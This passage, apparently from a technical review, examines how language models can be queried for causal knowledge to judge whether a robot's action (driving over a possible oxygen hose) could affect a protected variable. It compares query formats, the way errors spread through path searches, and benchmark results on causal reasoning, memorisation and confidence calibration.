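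Asking for the whole graph at once takes even fewer queries. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), the model receives a list of all the variables and must return only direct edges, each with one probability that the link exists and another for its direction. Ban, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *From Query Tools to Causal Architects*, use three prompts to have the model explain what each variable means, list the direct edges, and then check its list. They don't trust models to tell direct causes from indirect ones, so they treat each listed edge only as a claim that the first variable is an *ancestor* of the second, meaning that some causal path runs from the first to the second.

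Such lists can leave out many true causal relationships. For a graph about car insurance, GPT-4 listed ten links. In all ten, the first variable was an ancestor of the second, but the graph contains 168 such pairs. An absent link may mean that the model considered the pair and rejected it, or that it never considered it. Treating these cases alike is unsafe when judging relevance, because a verdict of "no path" depends on the absent links.

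### Causal order

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking for a *causal order* instead of a full graph. A causal order ranks the variables so that every cause comes before its effects. A perfect expert's answers about pairs of variables always give a correct order, even when they give a wrong graph.

Real models contradict themselves too often for this to work with pairs of variables, so Vashishtha and colleagues ask about groups of three. The model draws causal arrows within each group, avoiding loops. Each pair appears in many groups, each time with a different third variable that might explain the connection. The researchers take the majority answer for each pair and use a stronger model to settle ties. A program then removes the least certain arrows to break any remaining loops and puts the variables in causal order. Covering every group of three among 186 variables would take 1,055,240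 questions, but another version asks fewer by trying only a fixed number of third variables for each pair.

A causal order is useful for estimating effects from data, because it shows which other variables to adjust for, but it is much less useful for judging relevance. A direct edge implies a path and a path implies an order, as *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* notes, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. Vashishtha and colleagues sometimes write as if ranking A before B meant that a path connects them, but their formal definition doesn't require one, since unrelated variables also need a place in the ranking. An order can therefore rule out an effect on a protected variable only if that variable comes before the novel one. When a vehicle drives over a hose, wheel load starts a chain of effects, so it will usually be near the front of the order, with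 few variables before it that can be ruled out.

The table shows the correct answers for both of the robot's possible hoses, using "load" for wheel load and "oxygen" for bedside oxygen.

| Format | Questions for n variables (n = 186) | Oxygen line | Vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each ordered pair | n(n − 1) (34,410) | load → flow, flow → oxygen, load → oxygen | load → suction |
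| Three options for each pair | n(n − 1)/2 (17,205) | the same three arrows | load → suction |
| LLM-BFS | at most n + 1 (187) | load → flow, flow → oxygen | load → suction |
| Whole graph at once | 1 to 3 | load → flow, flow → oxygen | load → suction |
| Order from groups of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 (1,055,240) | load, flow, oxygen | load before suction, oxygen anywhere |
| Direct question about the path | 1 for each protected variable | yes | no |

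### Variables that nobody listed

All the formats except the last start from a list of variables, and a novel state may involve variables that aren't on it. If the robot's list includes wheel load and bedside oxygen but not flow through a hose, the model is unlikely to connect the two.

*Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2024) tests whether models can fill such gaps. The researchers removed variables from known causal graphs. In the easier versions, the model picked the missing variable from a list that included wrong answers, and in a harder one it had to name the variable unaided. They also had models fill in up to ten missing *mediators*, which are variables in the middle of a path, like the flow in the hose. They consider models especially promising for mediators, which people are less likely to know in advance than the cause and outcome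 they are studying.

However, an incomplete graph gives the model strong hints about what is missing. The robot in the corridor has no such graph, and it may also need variables that aren't mediators, such as the safety of the nurse behind it.

The most important missing variable is the hose's purpose. In the invented figures used earlier, only one unlabelled hose in ten carries oxygen. If a model's answer assumes the most likely kind of hose, the answer will be that driving over it is safe, which is wrong for every oxygen line. Since a relevance judgement is about what *could* be affected, a better method is to list the hose's plausible purposes, look for a causal path under each, and flag the hose if there is a path under any of them.

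Adding a variable to a list of 186 means asking the model another 372 yes-or-no questions about ordered pairs. If the new variable is a mediator, it also replaces one arrow with two, and the model has to find both.

### Searching for a path

Once the arrows are in place, a program can compute the verdict. It starts at the variable that the novel thing changes and follows the arrows, marking every variable it reaches, until it finds no new ones. If it has marked the protected variable, the verdict is "at risk", and otherwise "safe". The search can also run backwards from the protected variable. A hospital knows in advance that it wants to protect bedside oxygen, so it could collect the possible causes of an oxygen failure before the robot encounters a hose.

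When a model gives probabilities, the verdict depends on how they are combined and where the cut-off is set. The sample answer in the prompt for *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* gives an edge a 0.9 chance of existing and a 0.8 chance of pointing the stated way, which multiply to 0.72 for the arrow. If both arrows on the oxygen path had that probability and were independent, the path would have a probability of about 0.52. A path of three such arrows would have about 0.37. A program that keeps every arrow above 0.5 would report both paths, while one that multiplies along each path before applying the same cut-off would report only the two-arrow path. For a patient's oxygen, even a 5% chance of a path may be reason enough to stop. Any such cut-off assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

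### How errors spread

A path can break if a few arrows are missing, and a few false arrows can create many false paths. The following examples use invented error rates.

Suppose a model finds each true direct edge with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It finds the two-edge path from wheel load to bedside oxygen with probability 0.6² = 0.36. If the list also includes the width of the squeezed hose, the path has three edges and the probability falls to 0.6³ = 0.216, although nothing in the corridor has changed. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of Alzheimer's disease whose longest path has five edges, which the same model would find with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

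Errors are unlikely to be independent. LLM-BFS gives the model its own earlier answers, and a model with little knowledge of medical gases may miss several edges for the same reason. When misses are correlated in this way, whole paths stay intact more often, but at most 60% of the time.

Arrows for indirect effects help as well, although researchers count them as errors when scoring a graph. In the three-edge path, suppose the model's answers about pairs also include each of the three indirect effects with probability 0.6. The program can then get from the first variable to the last by several routes, and the chance that at least one is complete is about 0.85, compared with 0.216 for direct edges alone.

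False edges cause the opposite problem. The Alzheimer's graph has 11 variables and 19 edges, so 91 of its 110 ordered pairs have no direct edge. If the model wrongly claims an edge for a quarter of these, it adds about 23 false edges. It also finds about 11 of the 19 real edges, so roughly a third of the edges it claims are correct.

A path search on those arrows is nearly worthless. Every ordered pair has at least a 25% chance of an arrow, so the search will on average connect at least 85% of the pairs, or about 94 of the 110. The true graph has no loops, so a path can run in only one direction between any two variables, and at most 55 pairs can be connected. On average, then, at least 39 verdicts would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate rises from 25% for single edges to at least 85% for the verdicts.

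Something similar happens with real answers. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about pairs of variables, its arrows for the 20-variable Child graph contained more than 3,000 loops, and all the variables in a loop can reach one another. Banning loops, as LLM-BFS does, means that at most half of the ordered pairs can be connected, but those may still be the wrong pairs.

False edges do more harm when the list of variables is long. In a random graph, large groups of variables that can all reach one another start to form once there is more than about one arrow per variable. False edges alone reach that threshold at a rate of about 10% with 11 variables, and about 0.5% with 186. A model that is accurate enough for a small graph may therefore be useless on a large one, even if its error rate per question is the same.

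### Asking about the path directly

The alternative is to skip the graph and ask the model directly, "Could driving over this hose reduce the oxygen that reaches a patient's bedside?" Each protected variable needs one question, and an error in one answer doesn't affect the others. If the model had the same invented error rates on this question as on single edges, it would identify 60% of real dangers, compared with 36% for the two-edge path and 21.6% for the three-edge one. Its false-alarm rate would be 25%, compared with 85% or more for the path search on the Alzheimer's graph.

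The assumption of equal error rates is generous to questions about paths, which may require the model to work through several steps at once. GPT-4 was right about all the directly linked pairs that Ban and colleagues sampled from the Child graph, but only half of the indirectly linked ones. Even so, under the invented rates, asking directly about a three-edge path misses fewer dangers than chaining direct edges if the model detects the path more than 21.6% of the time.

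A direct answer is harder to check, however. If the answer is only "no", nobody can tell whether it rests on ruling out an oxygen line or on assuming that the hose belonged to a vacuum cleaner. With a path of separate arrows, a porter can see that the verdict depends on what the hose carries, and can follow the hose to the wall to find out. Asking the model to explain a "yes" gives the porter the same information, but a "no" has no path to explain, so it helps to ask what kind of hose the answer assumes and what else the hose might be.

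## Accuracy, typical errors and confidence on familiar variables

The error rates in the last section were invented. Measured rates come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Causal benchmarks test two different abilities. Some use real variables, such as smoking and lung cancer, and test what a model already believes about them. Others use variables the model has learned nothing relevant about, give all the necessary facts in the question, and test the model's reasoning. Only the first kind measures a causal prior directly.

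### Asking about real variables

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, was an early study of named variables. They gave language models the names of two variables, without measurements, and asked which one causes the other. They also asked counterfactual questions and questions about the causes of particular events. The survey by Wan and colleagues gives a typical question about direction: is it more likely that lung cancer causes smoking, or that smoking causes lung cancer?

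A question in this form presupposes a link between the two variables, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. The hospital robot has a harder problem because it doesn't know whether the hose affects the patient's oxygen at all. A model could get every question about direction right and still raise false alarms about hundreds of unrelated variables. To measure false alarms, researchers must also ask about pairs with no link, which are the large majority in most causal graphs.

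### Reasoning from stated facts

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish between causal knowledge gained through experience, such as knowing that a hot stove burns, and causal reasoning by formal rules. Their benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests only formal reasoning. Each of its roughly 208,000 items lists the correlations among two to six variables with names like A and B and states that no other variables are involved. The model must decide whether a proposed causal claim follows.

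For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Only the graph A → C ← B fits, so we can conclude that A directly causes C. Now suppose all three correlate, but A and C are independent once we know B. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, C → B → A, and A ← B → C. A causes B in only one of them, so we can't conclude that A causes B.

On Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from stated correlations, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.29, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. BART MNLI, an older model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest of the 17 models, with 0.33. GPT-4 was right on 65% of items, but always answering "doesn't follow" would have been right on 85%. After further training on Corr2Cause, the highest F1 rose to 0.95. That model's score fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the claims, and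 to 0.68 when they took the variable names from the other end of the alphabet. All these models are now several generations old.

CLadder, another 2023 benchmark from a team led by Zhijing Jin, covers all three of Pearl's layers. Each item combines a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, a program that calculates the answer, and a template that turns everything into a question in ordinary language, according to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025). The first models tested on it did slightly better than chance. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%.

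Clarke and colleagues doubt that this shows progress in causal reasoning, because the program that generates CLadder's questions leaves clues to the answers. Many questions give the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment would raise it. Solving these properly means using the causal graph to check whether a common cause explains the difference, but comparing the first two percentages nearly always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% after training on surface features of the questions. Since CLadder has been public since 2023, newer language models may have learned the same clues in training.

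They also removed information that the reasoning requires. Removing the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the questions unanswerable, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some of that margin might come from general knowledge, since many CLadder items describe everyday things. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from other researchers, every frontier model tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2% (chance is 50%).

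This evidence shows that a high CLadder score doesn't establish formal reasoning, but the evidence doesn't rule out that the models reason formally. Nobody outside the companies can check whether CLadder was in the training data. The random forest also scored 79% on CounterBench after training only on CLadder, so the language models had not learned the same set of clues.

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests formal inference in a way that makes clues in the wording less likely to help. Each of the 1,300 items comes from a hidden SCM with yes-or-no variables. The model being tested receives tables of outcomes under several interventions and has to write the SCM's equations. For instance, if Y is always the opposite of R, even when an intervention sets R, the equation is Y = not R. A program then runs the model's equations under interventions that were not in the tables.

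When the items didn't show the order of the variables, GPT-5.4 did best of the language models. It identified each variable's direct causes with an F1 of 0.89, but got every arrow right in only 28% of items. Its equations reproduced every table and every new intervention in 29% of items, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A search program written for the task reached 54%. The language models had one attempt and no tools, so a model that could write and run such a program might do much better.

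GPT-5.4 did better when it was given a working SCM and asked for a different one that fitted the same tables, along with an experiment to tell the two apart. It succeeded in 84% of items, mostly by making small changes to the supplied SCM. Frontier models can therefore do a fair amount of formal causal reasoning, and much of their difficulty is in inferring the whole structure from data.

### Why a poor reasoner can have a useful prior

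In these tests the model has all the relevant data and knows nothing about the variables. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls CLadder's test environment closed because the question includes the causal graph and the numbers. A causal prior is meant for the opposite situation, in which the system has no data but the variables have familiar names. For example, a hospital porter who has never heard of conditional independence would probably fail Corr2Cause, but he knows that a flattened hose carries less gas, so his judgment about the hose would be useful.

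Success on the formal tests is equally weak evidence about a model's prior, because a model could solve every ReplaySCM item without knowing that patients depend on piped oxygen.

Weakness in formal reasoning matters when a relevance judgement requires reasoning as well as recall. A model may recall both links in a causal path but fail to combine them, or recall the right graph but misinterpret new data about it. But only questions about familiar variables can show how often the model is right about them.

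### Twelve models and six published graphs

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models about every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, 41,354 pairs in all. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Seven were small (4 to 14 billion parameters) and five were large (31 to 72 billion). Using five styles of prompt for each pair brought the total to about 2.5 million queries.

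The simplest prompt gave the general subject and the names of the two variables. A second style added definitions, and a third also asked the model to think step by step. The other two styles included five worked examples, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Every prompt required a yes or no answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

The table gives average scores for small and large models. The last column is the F1 a judge would get by always answering yes, calculated from the number of edges in each graph.

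| Reference graph | Variables, edges | Precision, small / large | Recall, small / large | F1, small / large | F1 if always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7, 8 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.32 |
| River Status (ecology) | 15, 25 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.21 |
| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20, 26 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.40 | 0.13 |
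| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39, 39 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.43 / 0.51 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70, 123 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Munin1 (muscle and nerve tests) | 186, 273 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.02 |

The models predicted far too many arrows. Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. On Munin1, fewer than 2% of the predicted arrows were in the reference graph.

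Precision looks poor on the large graphs partly because real edges are rare there. In AsiaM, 19% of the ordered pairs have a direct edge, compared with 0.8% in Munin1. Picking pairs at random would therefore give a precision of 0.8% on Munin1, less than half what the models achieved. Relative to such simple baselines, the models did worst on River Status, where their F1 of about 0.3 is not far above the 0.21 for always answering yes.

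Differences in how common edges are complicate Kumar and colleagues' account of what makes a graph difficult. They note that the weakest model on River Status had a higher F1 than the best model on Coal Gasifier or Munin1, and say this is consistent with River Status having plainer descriptions. But always answering yes also scores about four times as high on River Status as on Coal Gasifier, so the comparison mostly reflects how common the edges are. The COVID graph is better evidence that subject matter affects difficulty. All its variables have code-like names and 45% of the descriptions contain acronyms, yet the large models' F1 was about three times the score from always answering yes. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because the descriptions refer to widely known ideas in public health.

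Larger models had a higher average F1 on every graph except Munin1, where there was no difference. The gains were large only on AsiaM and COVID.

### The prompt can matter more than the model

Recall can depend heavily on the prompt. When Llama-3.3-70B was given definitions and had to answer immediately, it found 16% of the real edges, averaged over the six graphs, with 30% precision. Having it think step by step with the same definitions raised recall to 84% but lowered precision to 20%.

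The difference was greatest on Munin1. With definitions alone, the model found one of the 273 directed edges. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it found about 249, but it claimed roughly 25,000 edges, nearly three quarters of all those possible. If used to judge relevance, the model would miss almost everything relevant or flag most things, depending on the prompt.

Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning generally made the models more likely to answer yes. The examples may have contributed to this because the answer was yes in three of the five, whereas only a few percent of pairs in the larger graphs have a direct edge. No prompt style gave the best balance of precision and recall for every model and graph. The choice of prompt therefore affects how many dangers such a system will miss, and whoever sets it up should measure that effect on cases with known answers.

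### Which arrows the models get wrong

Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs without a direct edge into three groups: *reversed* pairs, where the edge runs the other way; *indirect* pairs, where the first variable affects the second through at least one other listed variable; and *other* pairs. The models wrongly claimed a direct edge for 36.0% of reversed pairs, 40.0% of indirect pairs and 28.2% of other pairs. Their answers therefore reflected to some extent whether variables were related, but they often got the direction wrong or classified an indirect effect as direct.

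Munin1 provides 83% of all the pairs, so these rates mostly describe that one graph. However, indirect pairs had a higher error rate than other pairs on all six graphs, and reversed pairs did so on five of them.

The models' wrong answers usually came with high confidence. Among the wrong yes answers, stated confidence was at least 80 for 84.6% of reversed pairs, 80.8% of indirect pairs and 78.4% of other pairs. Requiring a confidence of 80 before accepting a causal arrow would remove only about a fifth of the false ones.

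The errors may have arisen because each direction was a separate question, so the models never had to compare the two. Kumar and colleagues tested this with four models and four of the graphs by offering three options: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or no direct edge. The errors persisted. On Munin1, the models still reported an edge for between 13% and 91% of the pairs that had none. Llama-3.3-70B found 99% of the edges that ran from the first-named variable to the second and none of those that ran the other way. It was evidently biased toward one position in the question, a problem that Lyu and colleagues try to counter by shuffling the options.

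A published graph is also an imperfect answer key. Kumar and colleagues had only one reference graph for each subject, and they acknowledge that a graph may lack some edges because of its makers' choices. Some of the models' "false" edges may therefore be real effects.

### Scoring the same answers as relevance judgements

In a relevance judgement, mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one still produces the right warning, but reversing cause and effect produces a false alarm. Suppose a patient's oxygen supply determines the reading on a gauge. A model that reversed this relationship would predict that the robot endangers the patient by bumping the needle.

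The table shows the study's answers from both points of view. The figure for direct edges is an estimate from the published recall scores, combined across all models, prompts and graphs.

| Relation in the reference graph | Share answered yes | As a claim about a direct edge | As a relevance judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | about 51% | correct | correct |
| Indirect path | 40.0% | wrong | correct |
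| Edge in the reverse direction | 36.0% | wrong | false alarm |
| Other | 28.2% | wrong | false alarm |

Counting indirect effects as correct raises the precision of the combined answers from about 2% to about 11%. That is still poor, because a yes raises the chance of a causal path only from about 8%, the share among all pairs, to about 11%. A no lowers it to about 6%, which would give the robot very little reason to drive on. These combined figures include weak models and mostly reflect Munin1, so they probably understate what a good model can do on a familiar subject.

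They also treat the answers as if the models had been asked about paths, which they weren't. Kumar and colleagues describe all five prompts as asking about direct causes, but the printed prompts ask whether A causes B, and three of them then ask for the model's confidence that A *directly* causes B. When a model answered no for an indirect pair, it may have missed the effect, or it may have identified the effect and classed it as indirect. The 60% of indirect pairs that received a no are therefore a mixture of missed effects and correct answers, in unknown proportions. Asking "Could A affect B?" might identify more of these paths, but it might also produce more false alarms, and we can't tell from the study which effect would be larger.

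The misses on direct edges are easier to interpret because a direct cause is a cause under any reading of the question. The models missed about half of these edges. Average recall ranged from 0.43 for small models on Coal Gasifier to 0.83 for large models on AsiaM. If these rates carried over to the hospital, a system that trusted a model's "no" answers would often drive over things that mattered.

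Chaining the answers into paths would not help. Across the study, the models predicted an edge for about 29% of the pairs that had none. A path search on Munin1's 186 variables starts to break down when that rate reaches about 0.5%, so most models' answers would connect nearly every pair of variables.

### Four ways to measure confidence

High stated confidence on wrong answers is less of a problem if confidence on right answers is higher still, because a system could then learn which answers to trust. Kumar and colleagues compared four measures of confidence:

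- *Stated confidence* is the number from 0 to 100 that the model writes next to its answer.
- *Logit-based confidence* comes from the scores that the model gives internally to "yes" and "no" as the next word.
- *Cross-prompt agreement* is the share of the five prompt styles that produce the majority answer.
- *Cross-model agreement* is the share of models that give the majority answer to the same prompt.

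Each measure's score is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Measure | AUROC, small models | AUROC, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Logit-based confidence | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Cross-prompt agreement | 0.66 | 0.77 |
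| Cross-model agreement | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence scored below 0.5, so on average the models seemed more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Part of this is probably an artefact of the prompts. Three of them ask for the model's confidence that A directly causes B, so "No, 0%" may be a reasonable way to express near certainty that there is no link. The study counts it as zero confidence in "no".

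Gemma-4-31B's results fit this explanation. On Munin1, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.01 when the prompt contained only names and asked for confidence that A directly causes B. With the step-by-step prompt, which asks only for "confidence", the AUROC was 0.87. The step-by-step prompt also added definitions and reasoning, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. That prompt doesn't work for every model either, since Llama-3.1-70B's AUROC with it was between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the graph. The artefact doesn't affect the finding that most false arrows came with a confidence of 80 or more, because both readings of the number are the same when the model answers yes.

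Logit-based confidence was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. The word with the higher internal score was right 55% of the time for small models and 62% for large ones, while the written answers were right 71% and 79% of the time. *Temperature scaling*, a standard correction that makes such scores less extreme, improved the calibration of one of the two models tested, but it can't correct wrong answers.

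Agreement did better on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant, and the test could not have shown that it was. Kumar and colleagues compared the measures on six graphs. Even if one measure does better on all six, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. Correcting for the six comparisons they made for each score multiplies this by six, to 0.1875, well above the usual limit of 0.05. For large models, both kinds of agreement beat stated and logit-based confidence on every graph, which is encouraging, but six graphs are too few to show that the advantage would hold on others.

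Good calibration alone would not make a measure useful for judging relevance. On Munin1, a judge that always answered no with 99% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated but would never give a warning.

Filtering by agreement removes real edges as well as false ones. Keeping only the large models' edges that at least four of the five prompts supported cut the number of edges by 45% and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, but F1 hardly changed because of the lost real edges. The filter is useful to someone who wants a tidier graph, but when the variable is a patient's oxygen, it reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real effects.

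### Which models the evidence covers

None of the 12 models is among the strongest closed models of 2026, which companies offer only as a service. ReplaySCM includes closed models available by May 2026, and Clarke and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol on CLadder, but both tests concern formal inference, so they don't show how often such models miss real links between named variables. The closest evidence is that GPT-5.2 did well on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, which are much simpler than a graph of 186 technical variables. In Kumar and colleagues' study, larger models did little better on the most technical graphs, but the largest had only 72 billion parameters, so extending that trend to frontier models would be a guess.

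Some of the best scores may reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Kumar and colleagues ran a *memorisation test* in which they gave each model the published source of a graph and a description of its subject, then asked it to list the variables without seeing the graph. A model failed if it listed nearly the right number of variables and included more than 85% of the real ones. Five of the 72 combinations of model and graph failed, all on AsiaM, and four of the five involved large models. Llama-3.3-70B, when next asked for the arrows, produced a graph one edit away from the published one.

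The models also scored highest on AsiaM, and size helped most there, so those results are the least trustworthy. Memorization can't explain why the models claimed too many arrows, since they did so on the other five graphs too. But passing the test doesn't prove that a graph is new to a model. Llama-3.1-70B named all seven AsiaM variables and passed only because it listed three extra ones, and a model could know many of Munin1's links without being able to list its 186 variables.

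## What happens when the causal graph was not in the training data

A model that has read a published causal graph can score well on it by reciting it, so a high score on an old public graph is weak evidence of how the model would judge a novel state, such as the robot's corridor with this hose in it, for which no graph has been published. Many of the standard test graphs come from the public collection of bnlearn, a statistics package, and some date from the 1990s, so models have had many chances to read about them. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Emre Kıcıman's team gave GPT-4 part of a popular table of cause-and-effect pairs, it could fill in 61% of the rest.

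### Asking a model to finish the graph

Srivastava and colleagues adapted this kind of test to causal graphs. They gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and part of its graph, and asked for the rest in three ways:

1. Given some of the variables, name the others.
2. Given all the variables and some of the edges, name the other edges.
3. Given some of the variables and the edges among them, name all the other variables and edges.

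The share they supplied was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. The table gives some of the resulting F1 scores. The last four graphs are newer ones that experts drew up after 2021.

| Graph | Test 1, name only | Test 2, name and variables only | Test 3 with 25% supplied, variables / edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.86 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 |
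| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.00 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.34 |
| COVID-19 Respiratory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| COVID-19 Complications | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Sweden Transport | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

GPT-4 reproduced the small classic graphs almost perfectly. Given each dataset's name and list of variables, it listed every edge of Asia, Cancer and Earthquake and added no wrong ones. Earthquake is the burglar alarm graph from the causal parrots experiments, where GPT-4 replied that it knew nothing about John and Mary. GPT-4 may have done better here because the prompt named the dataset.

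On larger graphs, GPT-4 sometimes reproduced the variables much better than the edges. It listed all 37 variables of Alarm, a patient-monitoring graph, from the name alone, but scored only 0.49 on the edges. The memorisation test that Kumar and colleagues used checks only the variables, so it could flag a graph as memorised even if the model can't reproduce its edges.

The scores on the four newer graphs were mostly zero. Srivastava and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the newer graphs are fairer tests, though they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

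However, the tests don't cleanly separate memory from general knowledge. When the third test gave GPT-4 three quarters of the variables in the COVID-19 Respiratory graph, the model named all the missing ones correctly, although the graph appeared in 2022 and the version in the main experiments had training data only up to 2021. It presumably guessed them from the context. Similarly, anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer can supply one edge of the Asia graph without having seen the graph.

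A score of zero is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 0.00 on the Alzheimer's graph when the second test supplied only the name and the variables, but 0.56 when LLM-BFS prompted it step by step with the same variables, so the zero evidently understates how much the model had learned about the subject. Some scores are also erratic. On the Child graph, the first test's score fell from 1.00 to 0.11 when the prompt supplied a quarter of the variables, which should have made the task easier.

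### Four graphs from after the cutoff

Srivastava and colleagues recommend testing models on graphs from scientific studies that appeared after the model's training data end. They offer four examples:

- *Alzheimer's* has 11 variables, such as age, education and brain volume. Five experts contributed, and the final graph keeps an edge if at least two of them agreed on it.
- *COVID-19 Respiratory* has 11 variables and follows the disease from infection to lung problems and symptoms. Between 7 and 12 experts developed it over repeated sessions, and independent experts then checked it.
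- *COVID-19 Complications* extends the respiratory graph to the heart, liver, kidneys and blood vessels. It has 63 variables, and its longest path has 23 edges.
- *Sweden Transport* has 11 variables that influence bus delays. Nobody knows the true graph, so experts listed ten edges that must exist and ten that must not.

LLM-BFS had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, which is the score it would get by claiming seven of the eight real edges and no false ones. On Alzheimer's its F1 was 0.54, or 0.56 in the full results table. The next table shows how GPT-4 did on all four graphs when given no data. The last column again gives the F1 for always answering yes.

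| Graph | Edges | Every pair, F1 | LLM-BFS, precision / recall | LLM-BFS, F1 | F1 if always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Respiratory | 20 | 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Alzheimer's | 19 | 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Sweden Transport | 10 | 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| COVID-19 Complications | 138 | not run | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On the two small medical graphs, most of the edges LLM-BFS proposed were correct (9 of 10 and 9 of 13), but it missed more than half of the real ones. A hospital using these answers to judge relevance could have acted on a proposed edge, but a missing edge would have been only weak evidence that two variables were unrelated. Asking about every pair of variables did no better on these two graphs than always answering yes. On the 63-variable graph, LLM-BFS found only five or six of the 138 edges. Srivastava and colleagues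 suggest that it lost context as it went deeper into the graph.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which came out after the graphs and may have been trained on them. It did better on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the COVID-19 Respiratory graph. They think text about these graphs was probably too rare for models to memorise, but they still recommend collecting new graphs every year.

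### Other reasons for the fall

Asia differs from the newer graphs in more than age. The five Alzheimer's experts, for example, disagreed substantially with one another. An edge that only one expert believed in counts as false, so the experts themselves would have scored below 1.00 against their joint graph, and no method can be expected to reach 1.00 on a question they haven't settled.

The scoring of the bus graph is even harsher. LLM-BFS's precision and recall imply that it claimed 16 edges, 12 of which were counted as wrong. The experts had ruled out only ten edges, so at least two of those 12 were edges they had neither confirmed nor ruled out.

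The Alzheimer's graph is probably harder than Asia as well. It has 1.7 edges per variable, compared with one in Asia, and the links between brain measurements are less familiar than the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) tries to account for difficulty by running two methods on a familiar dataset and an unfamiliar one. The familiar dataset was Child, and the researchers built the other from public records in a form that no model is likely to have seen. A version of LLM-BFS did worse than the paper's own method on both, but the gap was much larger on the unfamiliar dataset. This fits the memorisation account, though the comparison uses only two datasets and the paper's own method also uses a language model.

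A broader comparison gives less support to that account. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* covers 26 graphs, all with disguised names. In the Asia graph, for example, the variable "asia", which records a recent visit to the region, became "endemic_travel". The researchers combined 18 answers from three inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The published F1 scores average 0.58 for the 11 graphs from bnlearn and 0.55 for 13 from bnRep, a less established collection from 2025. Scores varied far more within each collection, from 0.25 to 0.82 in bnRep alone. Fame therefore seems to have mattered little once the names were disguised, although the models may have read about graphs in both collections.

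The combined answers still scored 0.84 on Asia, a score consistent with 11 claimed edges, including all eight real ones. Much of Asia's causal structure may therefore be ordinary medical knowledge that a model can supply without recognising the benchmark. A graph about the risks and benefits of COVID-19 vaccines must be decades newer than Asia, and the score on it was almost as high, at 0.82.

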